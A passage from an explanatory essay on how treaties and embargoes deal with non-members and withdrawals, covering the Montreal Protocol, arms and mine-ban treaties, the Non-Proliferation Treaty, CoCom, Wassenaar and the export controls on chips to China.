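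One reward for developing countries was a grace period in which they could increase their use of the chemicals before cutting it. The other was a fund to pay their extra costs of complying, which members created at a meeting in London in 1990, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had large populations that were about to buy refrigerators and could manufacture CFCs themselves, so a trade ban alone might not have persuaded them to join.

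The fund avoids the quarrel Nordhaus feared, at least in part, because it pays compliance costs rather than dividing up a general surplus. Members still argue about the total every three years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) gives an expert estimate of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the needs of 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 members approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The previous total was just under $1 billion, but several donors had complained that much of it was left over, so the amount countries can spend may not fall by as much.

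On 16 September 2009, the Montreal Protocol and its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, became the first treaties in United Nations history to reach universal membership, according to *Treaties and Decisions*, an archived page on the ozone treaties. This was twenty years after the protocol took effect.

Members kept pressing states to take part as they added new chemicals to the treaty. A state that has not accepted an amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals in it, so belonging to the original treaty does not protect it from the later trade bans. All the amendments except the newest have 197 ratifications. In 2025 members restricted a fellow member's trade for the first time, suspending North Korea's right to trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many uses. Now that no states remain outside the treaty, the trade rules have become a way to enforce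 compliance among members.

### Trade bans or cheap substitutes?

The negotiators disagreed about the purpose of the trade rules. Duncan Brack, who studied trade under the protocol, reports that some thought the main purpose was to bring in as many states as possible. Others saw wider membership as a side-effect of stopping companies from moving their factories to countries without limits.

Some statistical evidence suggests that the Montreal Protocol's trade ban brought states in. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate whether one state's decision made others more or less likely to follow. In ordinary free-riding, each new member gives the rest less reason to join. Barrett and Dannenberg report that Wagner found the opposite for the Montreal Protocol, where early members drew in others because of the trade ban.

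Later research suggests the same but cannot establish the cause. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that states which opened their trade tended to ratify the protocol's amendments faster. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 environmental agreements, associates trade restrictions with more amendments. Governments may put such restrictions in the treaties they already take most seriously, which would produce the same pattern.

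Substitutes also made a great difference, because manufacturers could replace CFCs with HCFCs, and later with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), without giving up refrigeration. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a cheaper substitute reduces F, the saving from not contributing, so a smaller club can attract the remaining countries. Likewise, in the ten-state example, one member's tariff is enough when joining costs 8 but far from enough when it costs 40.5. If replacing CFCs had been as expensive as replacing coal and oil, a ban on trade in refrigerants would have been a trivial penalty by comparison.

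The two causes also reinforced each other. Companies have more reason to develop a substitute when two-thirds of the market is about to close to the old product, and governments have less reason to resist a ban if their factories can switch. Because the substitutes, the ban and the fund all arrived within a few years, the ratification record can't be used to determine precisely how much each contributed.

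The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits HFCs because they warm the climate, offers limited evidence on whether penalties bring states in. Its ban on trade with non-members does not begin until 2033, yet by November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 members had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Most states evidently did not need to face a penalty before joining, though some may have anticipated one. The African states still outside are Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan. War and weak administration probably explain some of these absences better than free-riding does.

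Most likely, cheap substitutes made the agreement possible, and the trade ban prevented outsiders from undermining it by becoming suppliers. Money made the terms acceptable to poorer countries. The ban also did unusually little harm to members, because they were already giving up the product they refused to buy. Non-members could do little to retaliate by refusing to sell it to them. A general tariff of the kind Nordhaus proposed would be more powerful but have neither of these advantages.

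### The European Union's carbon border charge

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism falls between a penalty and a reward. Since January 2026 it has charged importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity for the emissions from producing these goods. The charge follows the price that EU producers pay for their own emissions. Importers can deduct any carbon price the exporter has paid at home, so the exporting country's government can collect that money itself by introducing its own carbon price.

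Nordhaus calls this kind of charge a carbon duty and doubts that it would bring many countries into a climate agreement. It affects only a country's exports, and most emissions come from things a country uses itself. Coal-fired power stations, for instance, were a major source of American emissions, but the United States exported less than 1 per cent of its electricity. In his model, carbon duties also did little to promote deep cuts in emissions. They are better suited to stopping factories from moving abroad, which some of the Montreal negotiators thought was also the purpose of their trade rules.

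So far, the EU's experience with its border charge is consistent with a modest effect. In 2025 Türkiye passed a climate law that provides for a carbon market, and China extended its existing carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium. The charge gave both governments a reason to act, but both had been planning carbon markets for years. It is too early to measure the charge's effect on trade because importers will not start buying certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027.

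Opposition to the charge began before the first payment, with Russia opening a dispute at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. That August, after the United States had raised its tariffs on European goods, the EU promised in a joint trade statement to work on giving American businesses more flexibility under the charge. The charge was only one part of a much larger dispute, but the episode supports Barrett and Dannenberg's doubt that a powerful non-member will simply accept a penalty. The threat of lost exports is even weaker against a state that stays outside an agreement to gain a military advantage over its members.

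## What happens when a non-member is a military threat?

Members of a climate treaty keep most of the benefit of their own emissions cuts when a non-member burns more coal. But members of an arms treaty could lose a war if a non-member builds a weapon they have given up. Negotiators saw this problem more than a century ago, and some wrote a remedy into their treaties.

### The general participation clause

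The Hague Convention of 1907 set rules for war on land, such as humane treatment of prisoners and a ban on poison. Under Article 2 (reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), the rules applied only between members, and "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention". Lawyers call this a *general participation clause*. Under the 1899 version (on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu), the rules applied when a war between members began but lapsed as soon as a non-member joined.

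The clause spared members from fighting under rules that one of their enemies could ignore. But it also meant that even a small non-member could cancel the rules for everyone else by entering the war. In 1914 Germany, France, Britain and Belgium had all ratified the 1907 convention, but Serbia had not, so the convention did not formally apply even in Flanders, where members were fighting each other. The governments mostly argued as if it did and accused each other of breaking it.

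After the Second World War, defendants at Nuremberg relied on the clause, since several of the states fighting had never joined the Hague Convention. The tribunal thought it unnecessary to decide whether the clause applied, because it held that by 1939 all civilised nations recognised the Hague rules as customary law.

The 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war abandoned the clause. Its members stayed bound towards one another even if a non-member was also fighting, but they had no duties under it towards the non-member. The Soviet Union had not joined, and Germany used this as one of its excuses for the way it treated Soviet prisoners, about three million of whom died. In September 1941 Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, objected that general international law still protected them, but his superiors overruled him. They had decided on a war of annihilation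 for other reasons, so Soviet membership might not have changed much.

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 narrowed that gap. Their common Article 2, quoted in Open Casebook's *Law of Non-International Armed Conflict*, keeps members bound among themselves when a non-member takes part in the war. It also binds them toward a non-member that accepts and applies the rules. Every state has since joined, so the provision now rarely matters.

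Members could drop the old clause because treating prisoners decently puts an army at little disadvantage, even when its enemy does not reciprocate. It may help the army, since enemy soldiers surrender more readily if they expect to survive. A limit on battleships, by contrast, can leave members weaker than a non-member that keeps building them.

### The naval escalator clause

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy did not accept these limits, and Britain worried about what they might build. Article 21 (in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand) therefore let a member increase its tonnage if new construction by an outside power materially affected its security. The other members could then make a proportionate increase. Britain used this *escalator clause* in 1936 to keep old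 destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

By then the bigger worry was Japan. It walked out of the next naval conference on 15 January 1936, and Italy also declined to sign, according to *Second London Naval Treaty*. The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without them in March 1936, but it limited only the size of ships and guns because Japan's absence ruled out a ceiling on the number of warships.

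The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced in full by NavWeaps, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The drafters prepared for a non-member with a clause aimed chiefly at Japan. If any power that had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept the gun limit by 1 April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches for everyone.

Under Article 25, if a non-member later authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, a member could depart from those limits as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the other members exactly what it planned and why. The members would then consult and try to keep any departures to a minimum. After three months, every member was free to depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise. Separate articles covered a member at war and other changes of circumstances. The drafters also specified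 in Article 29 that nothing in the treaty was a precedent for any future one.

Members used both provisions within two years. Japan rejected the gun limit in 1937, so the maximum rose to 16 inches, and the United States put guns of that size on its next battleships. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its new King George V class because it was in a hurry and a redesign would have delayed the ships. A schedule approved in January 1936 called for Britain to lay down ten battleships by 1940–41, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site.

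In February 1938 the three members asked Japan whether it was building ships over the limits, and Japan refused to say. They gave notice under Article 25 at the end of March, and in June they agreed to raise the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons. Japan had laid down the *Yamato* the previous November. It displaced more than 60,000 tons and had 18-inch guns, so the new limit was still far too low to match it. When war began in September 1939, Britain and France suspended the treaty.

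Members can only use an escalator clause to respond to what they know about the non-member's weapons. Navy General Board describes the clause as a hedge by democracies that lacked solid evidence for their suspicions. In 1938 the members had to treat Japan's silence as evidence, which was sensible but gave them little basis for deciding how far to raise the limit.

The clause let the three governments respond together without any of them leaving, and they kept exchanging information about their building programmes. But they were on friendly terms and unlikely to fight one another. If the members of an arms treaty are rivals, each increase a member makes to counter the outsider also threatens the other members, who will want increases of their own.

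### The missile treaty and China

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals of this kind. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. China, which was not a member, went on to build many missiles in that range.

When the United States left the treaty in 2019, American officials complained about both Russia and China, but for different reasons. They accused Russia, a member, of cheating. The United States first publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which American officials later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire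 cruise missiles. In December 2018 the other NATO governments endorsed the American charge.

China was not a member of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, so it had not violated it. Critics argued that the treaty restricted American missiles in Asia but not Chinese ones. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member. John Bolton, who was President Trump's national security adviser in 2018, had argued as early as 2011 that the treaty should take in more countries or end. Trump mentioned both Russia and China when he announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave.

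The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, formally citing Russia's missile as a violation, and the treaty ended six months later. Legally, this was a much stronger ground than a non-member's missiles. A member may respond to another member's serious breach, but it is hard to claim surprise that a state never bound by the treaty has missiles.

How much each argument influenced the decision is harder to tell. The Obama administration had made the same charge against Russia and stayed in the treaty, which suggests that the violation did not make exit inevitable. Later US actions also suggest that Asia was a concern. The day after the treaty ended, the new defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to put such missiles there, and in April 2024 the army took a launcher for them to the Philippines. Most likely, Russia's conduct justified the exit and won allied support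 for it, while China's missiles left few people in Washington eager to save the treaty. Critics pointed out that the United States could still threaten Chinese targets from ships and aircraft, which the treaty had never covered.

Russia had worried about non-members too. In 2007 President Putin complained that several of Russia's neighbours had missiles that Russia could not build, and that October Russia and the United States jointly invited other states to accept the ban, but none did. China had little reason to, since it would have had to destroy most of its missile force in exchange for restraint that the two members were already showing.

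An escalator clause would probably not have saved this treaty. These missiles travel on trucks, so launchers that the United States bought for use against China could have gone to Europe instead. The negotiators considered a regional exception in the 1980s, when one plan would have let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads in Asia. They dropped it, partly because a complete ban was easier to verify. The treaty also had only two members, so it could not continue as a smaller agreement when one of them left. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound even by its own moratorium on deploying such missiles.

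### Five states leave the mine ban

The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty began in March 2025, when four defence ministers advised their governments to leave. The *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence, justifies this advice by their forces' need for "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland came to the same view in April.

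| State | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The treaty requires a departing state to explain its withdrawal, and the five explanations are in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), *Latvia* (2025), *Lithuania* (2025), *Finland* (2025) and *Poland* (2025). Poland argued that an enemy could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Latvia, which had destroyed its last stockpiled mines in 2010, argued that mines combined with other weapons were irreplaceable. Estonia called its exit "a limited and proportionate response". Finland's notice, the shortest, refers to preparing for long and large-scale warfare but does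 not name Russia.

Lithuania made the most direct argument about non-members. It said that belonging to the treaty did not ensure that a state's own territory would stay free of mines, because Russia, a non-member, had laid them widely in Ukraine, a member.

That is true, but it does not fully explain why Lithuania wanted mines. A minefield slows an invading army whether or not the invader lays mines too. The five states wanted mines to use against Russian troops, not to match Russian mines, so they might well have left the treaty even if Russia had joined and complied. In the battleship case, by contrast, the members wanted larger ships because Japan might have them.

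Other causes also played a part. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study of Finland's decision by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), most emphasises changed assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the war in Ukraine. It also lists political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy.

The rule against leaving in wartime, which holds Ukraine to the ban, may have hastened the departures. It applies even to a state that gave notice in peacetime, if that state is at war when the six-month notice period ends. A speaker in UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) explained that the five withdrawals were lawful because none of these states was then at war. The rule exists to stop members from dropping the ban when it matters most, but it also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave in peacetime,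 before it knows whether it will need the mines.

The remaining members objected but imposed no penalty. In *Statement by the 22MSP President*, Ichikawa (2025), the Japanese diplomat chairing that year's meeting of members, expressed "deep regret" and noted that no state had ever withdrawn before. Abramson reports that members called the exits a setback at the December meeting, while some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the final text was too weak.

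The five states have since been preparing to use their new freedom. The day before Poland's exit took effect, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours of a threat, according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026). Finland's armed forces want a million mines from Finnish manufacturers for about €100 million, with production to begin in 2028. They had signed no contracts as of October 2026, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). Later that month, Estonia's parliament lifted a ban on moving anti-personnel mines across the country, according to Ukrinform's *В Естонії скасували заборону на перевезення протипіхотних мін* (2026).

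Cooperation with neighbours that stayed is already becoming awkward. Finland and Sweden plan to fight side by side, but Sweden is still a member and interprets the ban strictly. FOI expects the allies to need a solution quickly, one that meets their operational needs and respects Sweden's legal duties.

So far only neighbours of Russia have left the treaty, and Reuters notes that one neighbour, Norway, has stayed. Before the withdrawals the treaty had 166 members and 31 states outside, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). It now has 162 members, because five left and Lebanon joined in 2026. Lebanon joined in the middle of a crisis, and both of its neighbours, Israel and Syria, are non-members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). A government's decision evidently depends both on whether it has a dangerous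 non-member next door and on whether it thinks mines would help against that neighbour.

The treaty's effects are mixed. Its members have destroyed more than 53 million mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2026), and most of those will never be replaced. Yet ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. The withdrawals cannot have caused this, since the earliest took effect four days before the year ended. Myanmar, a non-member in civil war, had 1,891 of the casualties, and Syria had 1,602 as people returned to mined land. The annual report behind these figures also found that Ukraine had used mines while still a member, which damages the treaty in a way that a lawful withdrawal does not.

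### A treaty that kept its members

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, faced more dangerous outsiders but lost far fewer members. Under the treaty, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may have nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire them. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five nuclear states promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

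India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. By the end of 2025, only one member had announced that it was leaving the treaty.

That member was North Korea, which had joined in 1985. When inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium in 1992, it resisted further inspection, and in March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice to leave. It suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because only one day of the three months remained. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The other members have never agreed on whether its exit was valid, and Finke notes that the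 United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate.

South Korea and Japan, the neighbours that North Korea threatened most, did not build nuclear weapons in response. South Korea had begun a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s but stopped under American pressure, and Japan has long had enough plutonium and expertise to build a bomb. Both rely on *security guarantees* from the United States, which has promised to defend them, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. This gives them some of the protection of a nuclear arsenal without building one. The United States could also threaten to withdraw the guarantee if they built their own nuclear weapons.

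These promises are credible only if the ally is willing to risk its own cities, and South Koreans have doubts about that. Polls there regularly find that about 70 per cent support having their own nuclear weapons, and in January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol publicly raised the possibility. That April the United States gave South Korea a larger role in planning for nuclear war, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would stay in the treaty.

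Some members without such protection also stayed in the treaty. Egypt borders Israel and has no ally pledged to defend it with nuclear weapons, yet it ratified in 1981 and has remained a member. It has protested in other ways, including by refusing to join the ban on chemical weapons while Israel remains outside the nuclear treaty. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined in 1994, after Russia, Britain and the United States gave it assurances about its borders. Russia broke those assurances in 2014 and again in 2022, but Ukraine did not leave the treaty. It depended on Western arms and money, which an attempt to build a bomb would have put at risk.

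### Inspections and suppliers

Inspections give members some of the assurance that Kant thought people need from each other before they are obliged to hold back. Each non-nuclear member agrees to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for all its nuclear material. Without inspections, Japan would have to guess whether South Korea was building a bomb, and would have more reason to start its own programme as a precaution. The system failed badly in Iraq, where a secret programme came to light only after the 1991 war. Many members have since accepted a further agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. In India, Israel and Pakistan, inspectors see only the sites that those governments have opened to them, often as a condition of buying foreign equipment.

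India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a non-member could also use members' exports. Canada had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier states began meeting in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. One of them, France, did not join the treaty until 1992, so a non-member helped to close the market to other non-members. The group now has 48 member governments and decides by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding.

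In 1992 the group adopted its most important rule, that members would sell reactors and fuel only to states that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. A state with a weapons programme cannot accept that. Staying outside the treaty therefore meant losing access to most of the world's civil nuclear trade, and India's nuclear power stations eventually ran well below capacity because they were short of uranium.

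India won an exemption in September 2008 without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. The United States wanted closer ties with India and had agreed in 2005 to nuclear trade, provided that the suppliers changed their rule. India offered to separate its civilian and military reactors, place 14 of the 22 under inspection, control its exports and continue its moratorium on tests. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter terms but gave way.

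Supporters of the exemption argued that India was never going to disarm, and that partial inspection was better than none. Opponents replied that it rewarded a state for staying outside. India could now run its power stations on imported uranium and keep its own for bombs. Every member that had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for access to this trade could see that India had gained access and kept its weapons. China later cited its earlier contracts to justify selling Pakistan more reactors, though many suppliers thought this broke the rules.

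Members have not left to seek the same terms as India, which was the worst fear. Few could have expected to get those terms. India was a large democracy that the United States wanted as a partner against China, and it had never been a member. When Pakistan asked for a similar deal, the United States declined. Exempting one exceptional state does less damage than a rule that any state could use, but it makes the group's other refusals look more political.

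### Measures that bind non-members

The Security Council, unlike the treaty's members, can impose duties on states that never accepted the treaty. Treaties bind only their members, but these states have joined the United Nations, and Article 25 of its Charter commits them to carry out the Council's decisions. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state, including India, Israel and Pakistan, to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups.

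After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Council ordered it to abandon its weapons and return to the treaty, and told all states to stop supplying its programme. Later resolutions cut off most of its exports. North Korea tested five more weapons and kept its arsenal, so the measures did not reverse its decision. But they probably showed other governments that leaving the treaty would seriously harm their economies.

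This power depends on the five permanent members, any of which can veto a decision. They are also the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. The United States has shielded Israel from comparable orders. In March 2024 Russia, which had been buying North Korean ammunition, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The sanctions remain legally binding, but Russia, which helped draft them, now helps North Korea avoid them.

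### Iran and the review conferences

Iran has the hardest position of any current member. It has long run a nuclear programme that its neighbours and the West suspect has military aims. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel, a non-member, attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. The agency estimated that by then Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further.

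Iran responded with a law that suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Britain, France and Germany started a procedure that restored the Security Council's earlier sanctions at the end of September 2025, though Iran, Russia and China disputed the procedure's legality. Some Iranian legislators called for withdrawal from the treaty. They could argue that membership had brought Iran inspections and sanctions without protecting it from attack, while Israel had stayed outside and faced neither inspections nor sanctions.

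At the end of 2025 Iran was still a member of the treaty. Leaving before it had a bomb would have signaled to its enemies that it meant to build one, and would have made it harder for Russia and China to defend it. A member can also stay in the treaty while keeping inspectors away from the nuclear material that matters, which damages the treaty without reducing the number of members.

Members review the treaty about every five years, by consensus. The 2015 conference failed over a plan for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which Arab members wanted so they could put pressure on Israel. In 2022 Russia blocked the final text over passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. Members scheduled the next conference for New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, and the attacks on Iran have added to these disputes. A failed conference leaves members bound by the treaty, which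 they extended indefinitely in 1995, but it weakens the bargain because states without nuclear weapons use these conferences to hold the five nuclear-armed members to their promise to disarm.

### Why states left one treaty and not the other

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all face a Russia armed with mines and nuclear weapons. They left the Mine Ban Treaty but stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since the states and the threat are the same, differences between the weapons and between the treaties must explain most of that choice.

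NATO's nuclear guarantee gives these states a substitute for having their own nuclear weapons. It is a poorer substitute for mines, which are meant to slow an invasion in the days before allied troops arrive. Ukraine's experience of occupation made those days seem more important. Latvia's claim that only mines could slow an invasion this way is disputable, but no ally could offer to do it from a distance.

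The military benefit of leaving a treaty also comes sooner for some weapons than for others. Finland can expect new mines, at €100 each, about two years after leaving the mine ban treaty. A state that left the nuclear treaty would need years and billions of euros to build a usable weapon, and the attacks on Iran suggest that it would be in the greatest danger during that period.

Other members also have far more reason to resist a nuclear exit than an exit from a landmine treaty. If Poland lays mines on its own border, Lithuania is probably safer and nobody in Brazil is worse off, so Poland and its neighbours could leave together and expect other members to do no more than express regret. A Polish bomb would alarm Germany as well as Russia and might lead other states to want one. States that benefit from another member's restraint will try to preserve it with guarantees, trade and, if necessary,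 sanctions. A large enough exit penalty could keep everyone in the agreement in the ten-state example, but members had no obvious reason to impose one, as they do when a state might leave to build nuclear weapons.

The five states also joined the nuclear treaty knowing that it allowed Russia nuclear weapons but not them, so Russia's arsenal, however threatening, was consistent with the terms they had accepted. The mine ban required its members to give up a weapon on the understanding that they could do without it. Once the five stopped believing that, they had little other reason to stay.

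The nuclear treaty is still vulnerable to such threats. Much of its stability comes from American promises made outside the treaty, and from the fact that most members never wanted nuclear weapons. In a speech to the Polish parliament in March 2025, Donald Tusk called for leaving the mine ban and said that Poland was talking seriously with France about protection by French nuclear weapons. He did not propose leaving the nuclear treaty, but he was already seeking French protection in case American protection failed.

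## How well do technology embargoes hold against the states they exclude?

The members of a technology embargo want to leave one state out, whereas most partial agreements would work better if more states joined. Members control something that state needs, such as uranium or advanced computer chips, and agree not to sell it, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did with India until 2008. An embargo doesn't need the target's consent, but the target can look for another seller, smuggle the goods in or learn to make them itself.

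### Why suppliers keep or break an embargo

Suppose three states make a machine that a fourth state, the target, cannot make. The target would spend 30 a year on these machines, 10 with each supplier. If all three refuse to sell, each gives up 10 a year in sales. But a supplier that broke the embargo alone could make all 30 in sales. Each supplier therefore keeps to the embargo only if it values denying the target the machines at 30 a year or more, three times the sales it gives up.

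Suppliers rarely feel equally threatened. A supplier that values denial at only 20 would gain 10 by selling. If the other two value denial at 40 each, they would lose 80 together from the sale, so they should be willing to pay the reluctant supplier 10 or threaten it with a loss of that size. Such an arrangement is easier to reach with three suppliers than with thirty.

An agreement among an embargo's members does not stop a supplier outside the group from selling the technology, which would leave the members with the cost of the embargo and none of the benefit. American law came to reflect this problem in 1988, when, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), amendments stopped the government from keeping unilateral national security controls on an item unless it found that the item was unavailable abroad.

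Even a complete embargo works only until the target can make the embargoed input itself. Members can stay ahead by improving their own technology faster than the target copies it.

### CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* describes it as a gentlemen's understanding, without a treaty. CoCom eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO state except Iceland. They kept a common list of goods, and a member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to the bloc.

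At first the United States could use its aid to enforce the embargo. A 1951 law provided for cutting off American aid to states that sold embargoed goods, and Western Europe depended on that aid. The threat weakened as Europe recovered. In 1957 Britain dropped the group's extra restrictions on China, and most other members soon followed.

Members also relied on exceptions, which became so routine that the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), counted them by number and value, with separate figures for computers. Exceptions let members share the cost of lost sales without leaving the group, but each one gave other members a reason to ask for their own. According to the National Academies, the United States persuaded its partners to stop allowing exceptions after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

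The most famous breach came soon afterwards. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-guided milling machines for ship propellers, according to Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. More precisely cut propellers are quieter, which makes submarines harder to track. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the equipment as a simpler model. An employee of a Japanese trading firm informed CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the affair became public only in 1987.

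*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) treats the sale of machines to the Soviet Union as evidence of CoCom's shortcomings. CoCom's unanimity rule could not stop a sale that the exporter had disguised, and CoCom had no power to punish anyone. The US Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years, which cost them far more than a CoCom reprimand could have. The military damage is harder to assess, because Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived.

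Members responded by controlling fewer products more strictly. According to a 1988 press report reproduced in Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, officials agreed to lift controls on some less sophisticated computers but keep them on powerful ones. This made sense because a long list lost members many sales and stretched the officials who had to check each sale.

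CoCom ended because the Cold War did, not because it had lost its bottleneck or its members. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's 17 members agreed on 16 November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. The Soviet Union had stayed well behind the West in computing throughout. It is uncertain how much the embargo contributed to this, because Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable chips and planners had chosen to copy IBM's computers instead of developing their own.

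### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and took in Russia, the main target of the old embargo. It now has 42 members, but China is not among them. Members agree on lists of weapons and of *dual-use goods*, which have both civilian and military uses, and tell one another about some of their sales and refusals. The lists are not binding. Each government decides under its own law what to license, and no member can veto another's exports.

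Because CoCom required unanimity, any member could block the sale of a listed item, whereas the same rule in Wassenaar lets any member keep an item off the list, which leaves it free to sell unless governments control it separately.

Russia has used this power since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that members still made small updates to the lists, but that a Russian veto stopped several additions. Russia has also been blocking applicants that meet every condition for membership, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The other members cannot easily expel Russia because expulsion would need Russia's own vote (WorldECR, 2024).

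Many members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have begun to control critical technologies outside it, a change that CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* dates to 2024. In September that year, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, introduced a framework for imposing such controls in smaller groups. States that adopt equivalent controls can buy many of the listed items from the United States without a licence, which rewards them for joining. The European Union has also added items to its own list that Russia had vetoed at Wassenaar.

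These smaller groups can move faster, and they leave out Russia, the state most likely to object. They also lose whatever warning Russia's reports provided, but the loss is probably small, since the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Russia has tended to treat information exchange as a chance to gather intelligence.

### How three states came to control chipmaking

On 7 October 2022, the United States began the most ambitious embargo since CoCom by issuing a rule alone, outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the rule aims to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. The rule covered the most powerful AI chips, the equipment for making advanced chips, and work by Americans for China's advanced chip factories.

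Advanced chips suit an embargo because few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Factories print the circuits with *lithography* machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. Japanese companies make other essential equipment, including machines that coat, etch and clean the silicon.

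The United States faced the problem in the three-supplier example when it acted alone, because its equipment makers gave up sales that Dutch and Japanese rivals could take. But the United States also claims legal authority over some foreign goods made with American technology, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so it could threaten to block those rivals' sales itself. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its terms.

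| State | Main controls | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips, chipmaking equipment, and work by Americans for advanced Chinese factories | October 2022 |
| Japan | 23 types of chipmaking equipment | July 2023 |
| Netherlands | ASML's more advanced machines using deep ultraviolet light | September 2023 |

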